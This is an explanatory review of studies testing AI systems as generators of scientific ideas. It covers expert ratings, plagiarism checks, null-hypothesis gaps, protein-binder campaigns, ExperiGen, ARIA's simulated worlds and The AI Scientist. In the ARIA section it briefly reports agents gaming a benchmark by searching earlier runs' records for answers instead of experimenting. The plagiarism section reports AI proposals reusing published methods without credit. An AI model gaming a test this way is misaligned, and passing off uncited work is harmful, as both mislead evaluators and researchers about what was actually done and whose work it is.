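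The blinding seems to have worked. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time. But the AI proposals were about 280 words longer on average, which may have made them look more thorough. Other studies have had more trouble hiding the source, and reviewers who can guess it may base their scores on that guess rather than on the idea. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four human reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI-written proposals and 72% of the human ones. Three AI reviewers correctly identified all 32 proposals.

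The reviewers also agreed little with each other. When the team split each idea's reviewers into two halves, the halves agreed 56% of the time on which ideas belonged at the top and which at the bottom. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers, who have results to judge as well as ideas, agreed 66% of the time at one AI conference and 72% at another.

### Proposals that repeat earlier work

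A reviewer who calls an idea novel usually means that it is new to them, but it may already have been published. In the 2024 study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to earlier papers as evidence that an idea was not new, though nobody had asked the reviewers to search for a source. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to presume that the AI's work was plagiarised and asked them to search for the source.

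The experts examined 50 documents, including 36 new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with a slightly cheaper version of the 2024 agent. The rest were showcase examples, four from the 2024 study and ten from The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's paper-writing system. Experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (its method matches one or two earlier papers step for step). A 4 meant a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier papers. The team then emailed the source papers' authors and adjusted the scores based on their replies.

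After this check, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) still had a score of 4 or 5, and none credited its source. The share rises to 36% if it includes claims that the team could not confirm because the source authors did not respond. The confirmed cases included two of the four showcase proposals from the 2024 study. One proposed to measure a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", which corresponded to the "weighted adjacency matrix" in a 2023 paper. That paper's authors agreed that the method was theirs.

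Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that telling experts to presume plagiarism could make them see it where there is none. In their replies, source authors upheld 12 of the high scores but lowered six others to 3 or below, which suggests that this did happen. Each expert also chose three proposals out of five, and may have chosen those that looked familiar. But the experts had limited time and could easily have missed sources, so the true share may be higher.

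A more serious problem is that the experts did not search human proposals in the same way. Researchers also reinvent existing methods without citing them, so it is hard to say whether 24% is unusual. *IdeaTaste* (2026) offers a partial comparison, checking AI proposals and 1,136 human papers from 2026 against earlier literature on automated research. The human papers restated an earlier approach or research plan many times more often than the AI proposals did. Some of those papers continue their authors' own previous work, which raises the overlap, and restating a method is not plagiarism if the paper cites it. Still, the result makes it doubtful that AI proposals are generally less original than human ones, and the stronger criticism is that they reuse earlier work without citing it.

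*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) calls this "automated plagiarism" and attributes it to how models generate text, regardless of the user's intent. Because the training data is private, users cannot reliably tell a new synthesis from a paraphrase of one paper.

Software does not solve the problem yet. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the methods of 480 existing papers as new proposals, then tested several detectors. Language models recognised the match about 89% of the time when given a proposal with its source. When they had to find the source through an academic search engine, as idea-generating agents do, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 51% and GPT-4o 69%. Turnitin, the commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals the team submitted. The main difficulty is finding the right paper, because the disguised version uses different terms.

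### Thousands of authors rate ideas based on their own papers

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far and covers mainly biology and medicine. The team collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) and invited their authors to rate AI hypotheses about the same questions. Of the 112,101 people invited, 6,749 (6%) took part. After removing incomplete and careless answers, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

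To give the models a fair starting point, the team had to separate each paper's question from its answer. OpenAI's o3-mini first extracted the paper's hypotheses from the full text, then rewrote the introduction as a short factual background that ended with the question. If a paper proposed that falling androgen levels make older people more prone to stomach disease, the question would be only how androgen levels influence stomach disease.

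A puzzle can still reveal the answer, which is called leakage. To screen for this, the team had software score how close each sentence was in meaning to the authors' hypotheses, with 1 as the maximum. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased 1,000 human hypotheses 20 times each, a threshold of 0.82 caught 95% of the paraphrases. The team then discarded any background or puzzle with a sentence above that threshold. Two people checked 300 of the remaining cases. One judged that 92% revealed nothing about the direction of the authors' hypotheses, and the other judged that 82% did not. Most of the disputed puzzles were about how to enhance or reduce something, which hints at the direction of an effect but not at its cause.

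The team gave the puzzles to 26 language models from eight companies, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek R1. Seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All 26 were at least a year old by the end of 2026. Each model proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had. The authors then saw five of the most distinct hypotheses and rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to study each one for a new paper.

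#### Missing null hypotheses

A null hypothesis predicts that something has no effect. Most studies include one as a formality, so that a statistical test can reject it. Bao and colleagues counted only null hypotheses that researchers actually expected to be true, such as a prediction that bilingualism does not affect mental control once social class is taken into account.

People rarely propose null hypotheses, and models almost never do. In one sample of 10,000 papers, the authors had proposed a null hypothesis in 103. Of the 18 models tested on that sample, Llama 3.1 8B proposed one most often, for 33 papers, and o1 did so for only one. Giving the models each paper's whole introduction made little difference. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did.

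The most likely explanation is that journals publish few null results, so few appear in models' training data. Training models to please users might also contribute, but the evidence is mixed: after such training, two small models proposed far fewer null results and another proposed slightly more. The prompt may also have discouraged null results by asking for "publishable" and novel hypotheses. The comparison also favours the authors, who often knew their results by the time they wrote the paper. A researcher who finds no effect can claim to have expected none.

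#### Diversity

Models without extended reasoning proposed similar hypotheses to one another. Reasoning models covered a wider range, and the team found no significant difference in spread between their hypotheses and those of human authors. This partly answers a question that the earlier 12-model experiment on consensus left open because it included no people. But the measure captures how far apart hypotheses are in meaning, not how good they are. The reasoning models were also among the least likely to propose a null hypothesis.

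#### What makes scientists willing to pursue an idea

Some people give high scores to everything. To allow for this, Bao and colleagues compared each rating with the same scientist's average. Their model of willingness to pursue an idea is approximately

willingness = 0.31 × probability + 0.13 × feasibility + 0.12 × novelty + 1.28 × similarity + other terms,

where every quantity on the right is a difference from the scientist's own average, and similarity is how close the AI's hypothesis is to the scientist's, with 1 as the maximum. An extra point for probability therefore counts for more than twice as much as an extra point for novelty. The coefficient for similarity looks enormous, but it describes a change from 0 to 1. A more realistic increase of 0.1 adds 0.13 points.

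Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI's ideas, even though their ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability did not differ significantly from those of junior colleagues. The effect was small. The most cited scientists in a field were 0.16 points less willing on the seven-point scale than the least cited. Social scientists gave the lowest ratings on all three qualities. Bao and colleagues suggest that this may be because the social sciences have many competing theories, which leaves less agreement for a model to reproduce.

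#### How rating ideas about one's own paper can bias the results

Authors know their subject better than almost anyone else, but they are not neutral judges of rival answers to a question they have just answered. The survey also showed them their own hypotheses before the AI's, so they may have judged the AI's against their own. They rated hypotheses close to their own as more probable and feasible, but less novel. Some of this probably reflects knowledge, since an author who has already run the experiment has good reason to believe its result, but the ratings do not distinguish that knowledge from attachment to one's own idea.

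Authors also knew that the hypotheses came from AI, and the survey included a warning that some might be intentionally weak. Either could have lowered the scores. Respondents resembled non-respondents in age, publications, citations and use of AI in their papers, but the comparison did not include their opinions of AI. Willingness to pursue an idea also depends on money, equipment and whether someone wants to spend more years on the same topic.

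More importantly, the study includes no ratings of human hypotheses. It can compare people and models on null hypotheses and diversity, but its expert ratings do not show whose ideas are better. The smaller 2024 study is still the better evidence on that question.

### Automated judges of novelty

Expert reviews are slow and expensive, so many developers ask a language model to judge ideas instead. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same instructions as the scientists and compared the ratings. The correlation never exceeded 0.35 on any quality, so the models' scores accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' scores. The models rated nearly everything as fairly good, while scientists often gave very low scores. Telling the models to use the ends of the scale made little difference.

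Other tests have had similar results. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* describes a purpose-built novelty score that correlated at 0.384 with expert ratings of 93 ideas. Simply asking GPT-5 Mini did about as well (0.385). *ResearchStudio-Idea* reports on RINoBench, a collection of 1,381 ideas with expert verdicts. Models often disagreed with those verdicts while giving reasons that sounded like the experts' own, so a convincing explanation is not good evidence that a model's verdict is right.

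Low agreement between models and experts partly reflects disagreement among the experts themselves. In the 2024 study, the best automated judge agreed with the reviewers 53% of the time, only slightly less often than the reviewers agreed with each other (56%). Bao and colleagues had one author rate each idea, so they could not measure how closely a second expert's ratings would have matched. A correlation of 0.35 might look less poor in comparison.

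The judges also preferred AI ideas. In a separate test on 5,000 puzzles, DeepSeek R1 rated AI hypotheses 7.30 for novelty and the human authors' hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rated them 6.67 and 4.36. Bao and colleagues treat this as a bias, and *RINI* (2026) cites another study in which models favoured AI-written research questions that human experts rated less highly. But the human reviewers in 2024 also found AI ideas more novel, by 0.8 points on a slightly longer scale. The judges may be exaggerating a real difference in how novel the ideas appear, but it is hard to say by how much without expert ratings of the same human hypotheses.

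A model trained on the scientists' ratings did better. Bao and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. The model gives each hypothesis *h* a score *r(h)* and estimates the probability that the scientist prefers *a* to *b* as σ(*r(a)* − *r(b)*), where σ converts any number into a probability. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded preferences, with wider gaps for stronger preferences. On new pairs in biology, the model picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated as more novel 69% of the time. Leading general-purpose models of the same type performed close to chance.

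The paper compares this with the 61% rate at which conference reviewers agree with each other, and concludes that the model exceeds human agreement. That comparison is too generous to the model, because the conference figure measures agreement between different people judging finished papers, while the model predicts one scientist's preferences and receives that scientist's own hypotheses as part of its input. Since scientists find ideas close to their own less novel, the model could do fairly well by measuring how far each idea is from those hypotheses.

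### Fewer null results in the literature

If scientists rely on models that rarely propose nulls, published papers might contain fewer of them. Bao and colleagues examined nearly 39 million medical and social-science papers from 2010 to 2025 and measured the share whose abstracts contained no statement that something had no effect or made no difference. This share had been falling, possibly because of reforms that encourage researchers to register studies in advance. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it rose in both fields, and more sharply in medicine, where more papers involve AI.

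The timing suggests a link to AI, but the analysis did not identify which authors used a language model to choose a hypothesis. Many medical studies take years, so much of the work published in 2023 must have started before ChatGPT existed. The team ruled out the possibility that AI editing simply removes null statements. They had a model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019, and the share of null statements did not change. AI may instead have steered researchers towards questions with very large datasets, where even small effects are statistically significant. Abstracts also leave out many null results that appear in the full paper.

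The average topic of papers in both fields also shifted faster after 2022, and in medicine the range of topics widened briefly and then narrowed. To illustrate why narrowing could matter, the team considered *n* studies of one question whose errors have a correlation of ρ. Together they provide only as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent studies. If ρ is 0.2, even a million studies are equivalent to about five independent ones. The value of 0.2 is an assumption, so the calculation illustrates a risk but doesn't show that it has happened.

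### What a rating measures

Experts value different qualities in an idea depending on what they have to do with it. In the 2024 study, reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). The scientists in the 2026 survey, who were considering how to spend their own time, gave most weight to whether the idea was likely to be true. Reviewers risk nothing by praising a bold idea that someone else would have to test, though the two studies also covered different fields, which may explain part of the difference.

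*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) plots the expert ratings from the first study and reports that ideas rated as more novel tend to be rated as less feasible. Si and colleagues calculated a correlation of only −0.07, so the tendency is very weak. Choosing the ideas that reviewers found most novel would therefore have lowered the feasibility ratings only slightly.

However, scientists can misjudge whether a hypothesis is feasible or true. Their ratings are good evidence of which ideas researchers would find attractive, which matters because a laboratory can test only a few, but they are weak evidence of which ideas are correct. One check is to wait and see what happens to similar ideas. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes HindSight, a benchmark that does this, and reports that AI judges can overvalue ideas that sound novel but never lead to influential work. A more direct check is to do the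 research. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had experts carry out both AI and human ideas, and the human ideas scored better on many measures.

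## What happens when the ideas are carried out

A prospective test checks a prediction made before anyone knew the answer, and it is better evidence than a rating. To compare a machine with people fairly, the test must also give both sides similar time, money and equipment, but many tests include no people.

### Adam and the missing yeast genes

Adam, the robot that King's group built at Aberystwyth, worked on baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast carries out certain chemical reactions, each of which needs an enzyme (a protein that speeds it up), but did not know which genes encode some of those enzymes. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how Adam looked for these genes. The program picked an enzyme with no known gene in yeast, found genes for the same enzyme in other organisms, and searched the yeast genome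 for similar sequences. It used each close match as a hypothesis about which yeast gene encodes the enzyme.

Adam then designed an experiment. If a gene encodes a certain enzyme, yeast without that gene should respond differently to nutrients connected with the enzyme's reaction. The robot grew strains that lacked the gene alongside normal yeast, with and without those nutrients, and measured their growth by how cloudy each culture became. It could set up to a thousand of these experiments a day.

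Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Its results supported 12 that had no earlier evidence. Another six were already in the literature, and Adam tested them only because its database was incomplete. One of the remaining two did not reach statistical significance. The other was probably wrong, although Adam's evidence for it was among the strongest. Sparkes and colleagues explain that the gene encodes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could by itself account for the unusual growth. Adam's model of yeast did not include this kind of regulation, so the program could not take this alternative into account.

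People confirmed only two of the 12 new findings by hand. *The Automation of Science*, the 2009 paper on Adam, describes manual experiments on three genes that Adam had linked to an enzyme for making the amino acid lysine. The proteins from all three genes had the predicted activity, but one of the genes was among the six already in the literature. Adam's own evidence for the other two was fairly weak, with *p*-values of 0.008 and 0.033. A threshold of 0.0025, which is the usual 0.05 divided by 20 tests, would have excluded both of them and kept the hypothesis that was probably wrong.

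Adam had no human competitor. The lysine enzyme had puzzled biologists for about 50 years, but it is unclear how many of them had looked for its genes, and none had a robot like Adam. People also did much of the preparation. According to the University of Cambridge, two of its researchers helped build the model of yeast metabolism and designed the basic format of the experiments.

### Experts carry out AI and human ideas

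The fairest comparison with people so far is the 2025 follow-up to the blinded rating study of AI and human research ideas. Si and colleagues recruited 66 researchers to carry out ideas from that study, and 43 finished, 24 with an AI idea and 19 with a human one. Each researcher chose preferred topics and then received a random idea on one of them, without knowing whether a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and they could change experimental details but not the method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing the source of the ideas.

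The mean scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, were:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas had higher final scores, but with only 43 projects, the difference could be due to chance. The difference is statistically significant on most measures if every review counts as a separate observation, but reviews of the same project are not independent. The study is good evidence that the AI ideas lost their initial advantage, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

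One reason for the larger fall is that the AI proposals included work that was impractical to carry out. Six of them called for people to judge the results, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring, while none of the human ideas needed that change. One AI proposal had excited reviewers because native speakers of several languages would rate the output. A language model did the rating instead, and reviewers of the finished paper listed this as a weakness. But leaving out all six projects did not change the study's conclusions.

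The more important reason is probably that reviewers of a proposal tend to assume the method will work. Several wrote that an idea would deserve publication if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished projects could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, used too much computation, or lacked a comparison with earlier work. They could see the same kinds of fault in the human projects, so the AI ideas must have gained more from the assumption that they would work.

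Chance may also explain some of the fall. The 24 AI ideas started with a mean effectiveness score of 6.00, whereas all the AI ideas in the rating study averaged about 5.5. The 19 human ideas started at 4.83, below their group's average of 5.13. Noisy scores that start unusually high tend to fall on a second measurement, and low ones tend to rise. If the losses are measured from the full averages, the AI ideas lost about 1.4 points and the human ideas 0.35. The difference between the losses then shrinks from 1.8 points to about 1.0, which is still large.

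Conditions were similar for both groups. Everyone received $20 an hour, a $600 bonus and their computing costs. Researchers spent longer on the human ideas (113 hours on average, compared with 94), but those with AI ideas knew their topics slightly better. Reviewers found that both groups followed the original ideas about equally closely. Scientists usually carry out their own ideas and know what they meant by them, an advantage this design removed. The study also covered only prompting techniques and a model from 2024, so the result may not hold for newer systems or other fields.

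### Claude's protein binders

A binder is a protein that sticks to a chosen target protein. Many drugs work by binding to a target, and designing a binder is an early step in developing such a drug. In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of a large test in which its Claude models designed binders and outside laboratories measured them.

In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, received the names of the targets, a protocol of about 16,000 words and a cloud computing budget. For each target, the model chose a surface to bind, ran open-source programs that generate protein shapes and sequences, scored the candidates with programs that predict how two proteins fit together, and delivered a ranked list of 30 designs. Adaptyv Bio in Lausanne and Twist Bioscience in South San Francisco made the proteins and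 measured binding without knowing which model had designed which protein.

| Campaign | Designs | Bound | Hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8, 13 targets at once | 390 | 88 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, 13 targets at once | 390 | 104 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, 15 targets one at a time | 450 | 158 | 35.1% |
| Opus 4.8, two targets one at a time | 90 | 4 | 4.4% |
| All | 1,320 | 354 | 26.8% |

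The models found at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic's headline range of 22% to 35% leaves out the fourth row, which covers two hard targets. Thirty of the 90 designs were extras that Anthropic's staff picked from the agent's pool by a fixed rule.

The models produced 1,440 designs for 16 targets, but one target clumped in the laboratory and its 120 designs gave no usable result. Twist tested 1,260 of the remaining 1,320, because the 60 designs for another target went only to Adaptyv. Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* describes these as 1,260 "protein binders" across 15 targets, but according to the technical report, there were 14 targets and about three-quarters of the designs did not bind. Adaptyv alone counted 336 binders, a hit rate of 25.5%. Anthropic combined the two laboratories' data using a rule it wrote after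 seeing the results, but the rule made little difference, adding 19 binders and removing one.

#### How certain the hit rate is

If *k* of *n* designs bind, the hit rate is *p* = *k*/*n*, and the usual 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For 354 of 1,320 designs, the formula gives an interval of 24.4% to 29.2%. But it treats every design as an independent trial, and the results depended heavily on the target. For example, 72 of 90 designs bound TREM2, a receptor on immune cells, while none of 90 bound maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein. Treating the 15 targets as the sample, rather than the 1,320 designs, widens the interval to roughly 14% to 40%. This is a better guide to what might happen with a new target, but it assumes that the 15 are typical, and most are well-studied proteins.

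The hit rate also depends on what counts as binding. Laboratories measure binding strength by the dissociation constant, *K*D, the concentration of target at which half of the binder's sites are occupied. A lower value means tighter binding. Some of the 354 binders had values of a few micromolar, which is weak. Counting only the 194 below 100 nanomolar would lower the hit rate to 14.7%, and counting only the 90 below 10 nanomolar would lower it to 6.8%.

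#### The comparison with human designers

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) puts typical hit rates today at 10% to 15%. This figure comes from Proteinbase, a public collection of designs by many teams for many targets. Since Claude's hit rate ranged from 0% to 80% across targets, a different mix of targets could easily account for a twofold difference in hit rate.

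A better baseline comes from six targets for which Adaptyv had run open design competitions and hackathons, with measurements in the same laboratory.

| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition entries that bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah virus protein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
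| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

To compare two rates, one calculates an interval for their difference:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂).

For the Nipah protein, the difference is between 2 and 19 percentage points in Claude's favour. For EGFR, it is between −3 and 11, so the two rates may be equal. The formula does not work for counts as small as those for 15-PGDH. Adaptyv describes Claude's rate on that target as more than three times higher, but each side produced only one binder. An exact calculation shows that one success in 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%. Shanehsazzadeh reports significant differences for the first four targets and none for the last two.

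The competitions were not an equal contest. Their entrants included non-experts, and their budgets varied. Claude could spend up to $10,000 on computing per target when it worked on one at a time, and about $3,600 when it worked on many. Its reading list also included the results of four of the six competitions, so it could learn which earlier designs had worked. Claude still did better on latent GDF-8, which was not one of those four, but Adaptyv tested those designs without the usual control proteins.

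There is also some evidence that much of the success came from the specialist programs. Another group had built an automated workflow around one of the same open-source design programs, and nine of its ten TREM2 designs bound. Of the top ten designs from each of Claude's three TREM2 campaigns, ten, nine and ten bound. Claude's ranking of its designs also predicted binding no better than the structure-prediction scores it was mostly based on.

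Anthropic's post says that Claude can design binders "as well as (or even better than) leading human experts". In the technical report, however, Shanehsazzadeh says that the team ran no matched campaign with human experts, and does not claim that Claude's designs are better than those an expert would get with the same tools and budget. The clearest advantage is the time saved. The campaigns took one or two days and needed almost no human attention once they had started, whereas specialists often need days or weeks to run the same programs. Anthropic's staff first had to write the protocol, though, and revise it over several trial campaigns.

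The best result is for RBX1, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. Anthropic had the competition's winning design remade and tested alongside Claude's. Claude's top-ranked design had a *K*D of 3.9 nanomolar, compared with 45 for the winner. Repeat measurements of the winner varied by a factor of about 1.8, so the gap is too large to be ordinary variation between tests.

#### What binding leaves open

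None of the tests examined whether a design does anything useful once it binds. Twelve designs bound TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation and is the target of drugs such as Humira. Earlier design efforts had reported no binders for TNFα, but nobody has yet tested whether these 12 block inflammation. Nobody has determined the structure of any design either, so the pictures of how they fit their targets are predictions.

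A drug would also have to be stable, safe and practical to manufacture, and work in cells, animals and then people. Anthropic notes that small binders of this kind are not a standard type of drug. The campaign shows that a model can propose proteins that pass a first physical test, but most drug candidates that pass such a test fail later.

### ExperiGen and the sign-up form

Testing takes much less work when the data already exist. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* describes ExperiGen, a system in which an agent proposes a hypothesis, receives the result of each statistical test, and revises the hypothesis in response, for example by adding a control for another variable.

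One dataset contained speeches from the US Congress between 2005 and 2007. An earlier program had found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" strongly predicts a Republican speaker. ExperiGen found the same pattern, but the effect disappeared when it controlled for the session of Congress. The phrase is used mainly by whichever party has the majority, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority.

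When data scientists reviewed the hypotheses that each system accepted, they rejected fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's, compared with 20–25% for earlier programs. The paper calls this share the false discovery rate. It depends on the reviewers' judgement and does not count true effects that a system misses. ExperiGen may miss quite a few, since in a separate test on 20 findings from published studies, its default model correctly validated 70% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones.

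ExperiGen and the earlier programs used the same language model, which makes the comparison reasonably fair, but ExperiGen also got several attempts at each hypothesis. To check whether the extra attempts explained its advantage, the team gave a simpler version the same number of model calls and had it generate all its hypotheses at once. Predictions based on ExperiGen's revised hypotheses were still 5 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the simpler version's. No human researchers worked on the same datasets.

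The field experiment tested one hypothesis, that website visitors are more likely to fill in a form if it is horizontally centred and has a soft shadow. A large consumer brand randomly sent half of its page traffic to the existing version and half to one with the new design. The new version brought in 15,100 sign-ups, 344% more than the old version's 3,400.

With random assignment and numbers this large, the effect is almost certainly real. However, the comparison was with the company's existing page, which may have been poor, not with a page that a professional designer had tried to improve. It is also unclear whether the position or the shadow made the difference, because both were part of the new design. This single success doesn't show how often ExperiGen's other hypotheses would pass a similar test.

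### Invented worlds with hidden rules

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) invented five simulated worlds for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and cause and effect. Each has about five rules that do not hold on Earth, so that models could not simply recall laws from their training data. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes an agent system called Albert that explored these worlds with simulated instruments for up to 24 hours and then submitted a theory.

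In the June 2026 results, GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every relationship in the cause-and-effect world, and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in any of the ecology, physics or genetics worlds. Newer models scored considerably higher than those from six months earlier.

The scoring is generous. ARIA ran each model three times per world and kept the best run, and a model that does well in 30% of its runs has a 66% chance of doing well at least once in three. There is also no penalty for wrong rules, so a theory with three true rules and two false ones scores the same as one with just the three true ones. ARIA did not have human scientists explore the worlds, so nobody knows whether three rules out of five is a poor result or a good one.

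A second task, which did include a baseline, required Albert to find a good alloy by adjusting 40 ingredients, with noisy measurements and a penalty for every experiment after the first 15. The baseline was an ordinary optimisation program that ARIA's staff wrote with the help of a coding tool. They already understood the problem, which gave the program an advantage over the agents. Letting Albert write its own code or keep notes from earlier runs did not reliably improve its score. With code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments per run, compared with 35 for GPT-5.4. In a real laboratory, the number of experiments could matter more than the quality of the alloy.

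ARIA also had to stop the agents from reading the records of earlier runs, because some had searched them for answers instead of doing experiments. This is a sensible way to solve the problem, but it would have invalidated the test.

### Papers by The AI Scientist

In machine learning, an experiment is a computer program, so an agent can do the whole project. Sakana AI's The AI Scientist was an early attempt at this. The first version, from 2024, modified experimental code that people had prepared. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test, found that the system could not get five of its twelve ideas to run. In another experiment, the system was supposed to compare four settings but used the same one throughout, which made the results meaningless.

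*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) separates runs that crash from completed runs that give a wrong answer, and counts only the second kind as evidence about scientific reasoning. The five programs that would not run are therefore better evidence of the model's coding ability in 2024 than of the quality of its ideas. The experiment with the wrong setting is more worrying because it produced a result that looked complete.

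Sakana submitted three manuscripts produced by the second version to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and the workshop accepted one. Sakana calls it the first fully AI-generated paper to pass "a rigorous human peer-review process". According to The Decoder, people supplied the topic and chose the most promising papers to submit. Sakana withdrew the accepted paper after review, as agreed beforehand, and acknowledged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

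The Decoder gives typical acceptance rates of 60–70% for workshops and 20–30% for main conferences. If each manuscript had a 65% chance, the workshop would accept at least one of the three with probability 1 − 0.35³, or about 96%. One acceptance is therefore unsurprising for three ordinary submissions, or even slightly weak ones. The result is also harder to interpret because people chose which three manuscripts to submit, and a researcher who could generate many drafts and submit only the best three would also do better than usual.

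*Nature* published a paper on the system in March 2026. An editorial in The Point says that peer review led the team to tone down its statements about automating the entire research process, because people had helped filter the outputs. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *AI Scientist (Sakana)*, the *Nature* paper reports that better underlying models produce better papers. The results from 2024 and 2025 therefore probably understate what the same approach can do with current models. The abstract of *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, 2026) warns that such systems could overload reviewers and add noise to the literature.

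## Tests against answers already known

Testing a new idea can take months, and nobody knows the right answer beforehand. A rediscovery test avoids both problems. Researchers hide a known result from an AI system, give the system the information scientists had before the discovery, and see whether it reaches the same result. They can mark the answer immediately and set hundreds of problems. But it is hard to hide an answer completely, and the people who set the problem already know which information matters.

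### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON, a simple example, looked for ratios and products that stay constant. It received each planet's average distance from the sun (*D*) and orbital period (*P*). If two quantities rose together, it calculated their ratio, and if one rose as the other fell, it calculated their product.

With modern figures, in multiples of the Earth's distance and in years, the search goes like this:

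| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so BACON calculates *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so BACON multiplies it by *D* and gets *D*²/*P*. *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so BACON multiplies them and gets *D*³/*P*², which is constant.

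Critics objected that people had already chosen the variables, and the table shows how much this helps. With whole-number powers from 1 to 3, there are only seven different ratios of *D* to *P* to check. Kepler was looking for a link between distances and periods in the 1590s but did not publish the law until 1619, partly because he was also looking for geometrical and musical patterns. Even the column of distances depends on a theory, since it assumes that the planets go round the sun. BACON showed that a few rules are enough to find the law in a table like this, but not that they would have helped someone who didn't yet know what to put in the table.

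### Google's AI co-scientist

The best-known rediscovery test of a language-model system involved Google's AI co-scientist, which the company announced in February 2025. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes a supervisor program that divides the work among several agents, all built on Google's Gemini models.

A generation agent drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate between scientists, and a reflection agent criticises them using web searches. A ranking agent runs a tournament in which it compares hypotheses in pairs, again through simulated debate, and updates their Elo ratings. An evolution agent rewrites hypotheses to improve them, and the new versions enter the tournament. Another agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, and a meta-review agent looks for patterns across the whole process that the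 other agents can use in the next round. Without web search, the reflection agent let through ideas that seemed new but were implausible.

Across 203 research goals, hypotheses the system produced later in a run had higher Elo ratings than earlier ones. On 15 biomedical goals, its hypotheses also came to be rated higher than the "best guess" answers of the experts who had set the goals. However, the system itself assigned the ratings used in both comparisons.

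Experts ranked Co-Scientist's outputs for 11 of those goals against those of three ordinary language models, without knowing which system had produced which. Its average rank was 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). That was the best average of the four, but random ordering would give every system an average of 2.5, so the experts' preference was slight.

### The gene-transfer test

Gottweis and colleagues also tested the system on a question from José Penadés's laboratory at Imperial College London about cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI builds its own protein shell, but to enter a new cell it needs a tail, which it takes from a phage (a virus that infects bacteria). Each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria, yet cf-PICIs occur in many species. Penadés's team had found that cf-PICIs can use tails from many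 phages, which lets them enter many kinds of host.

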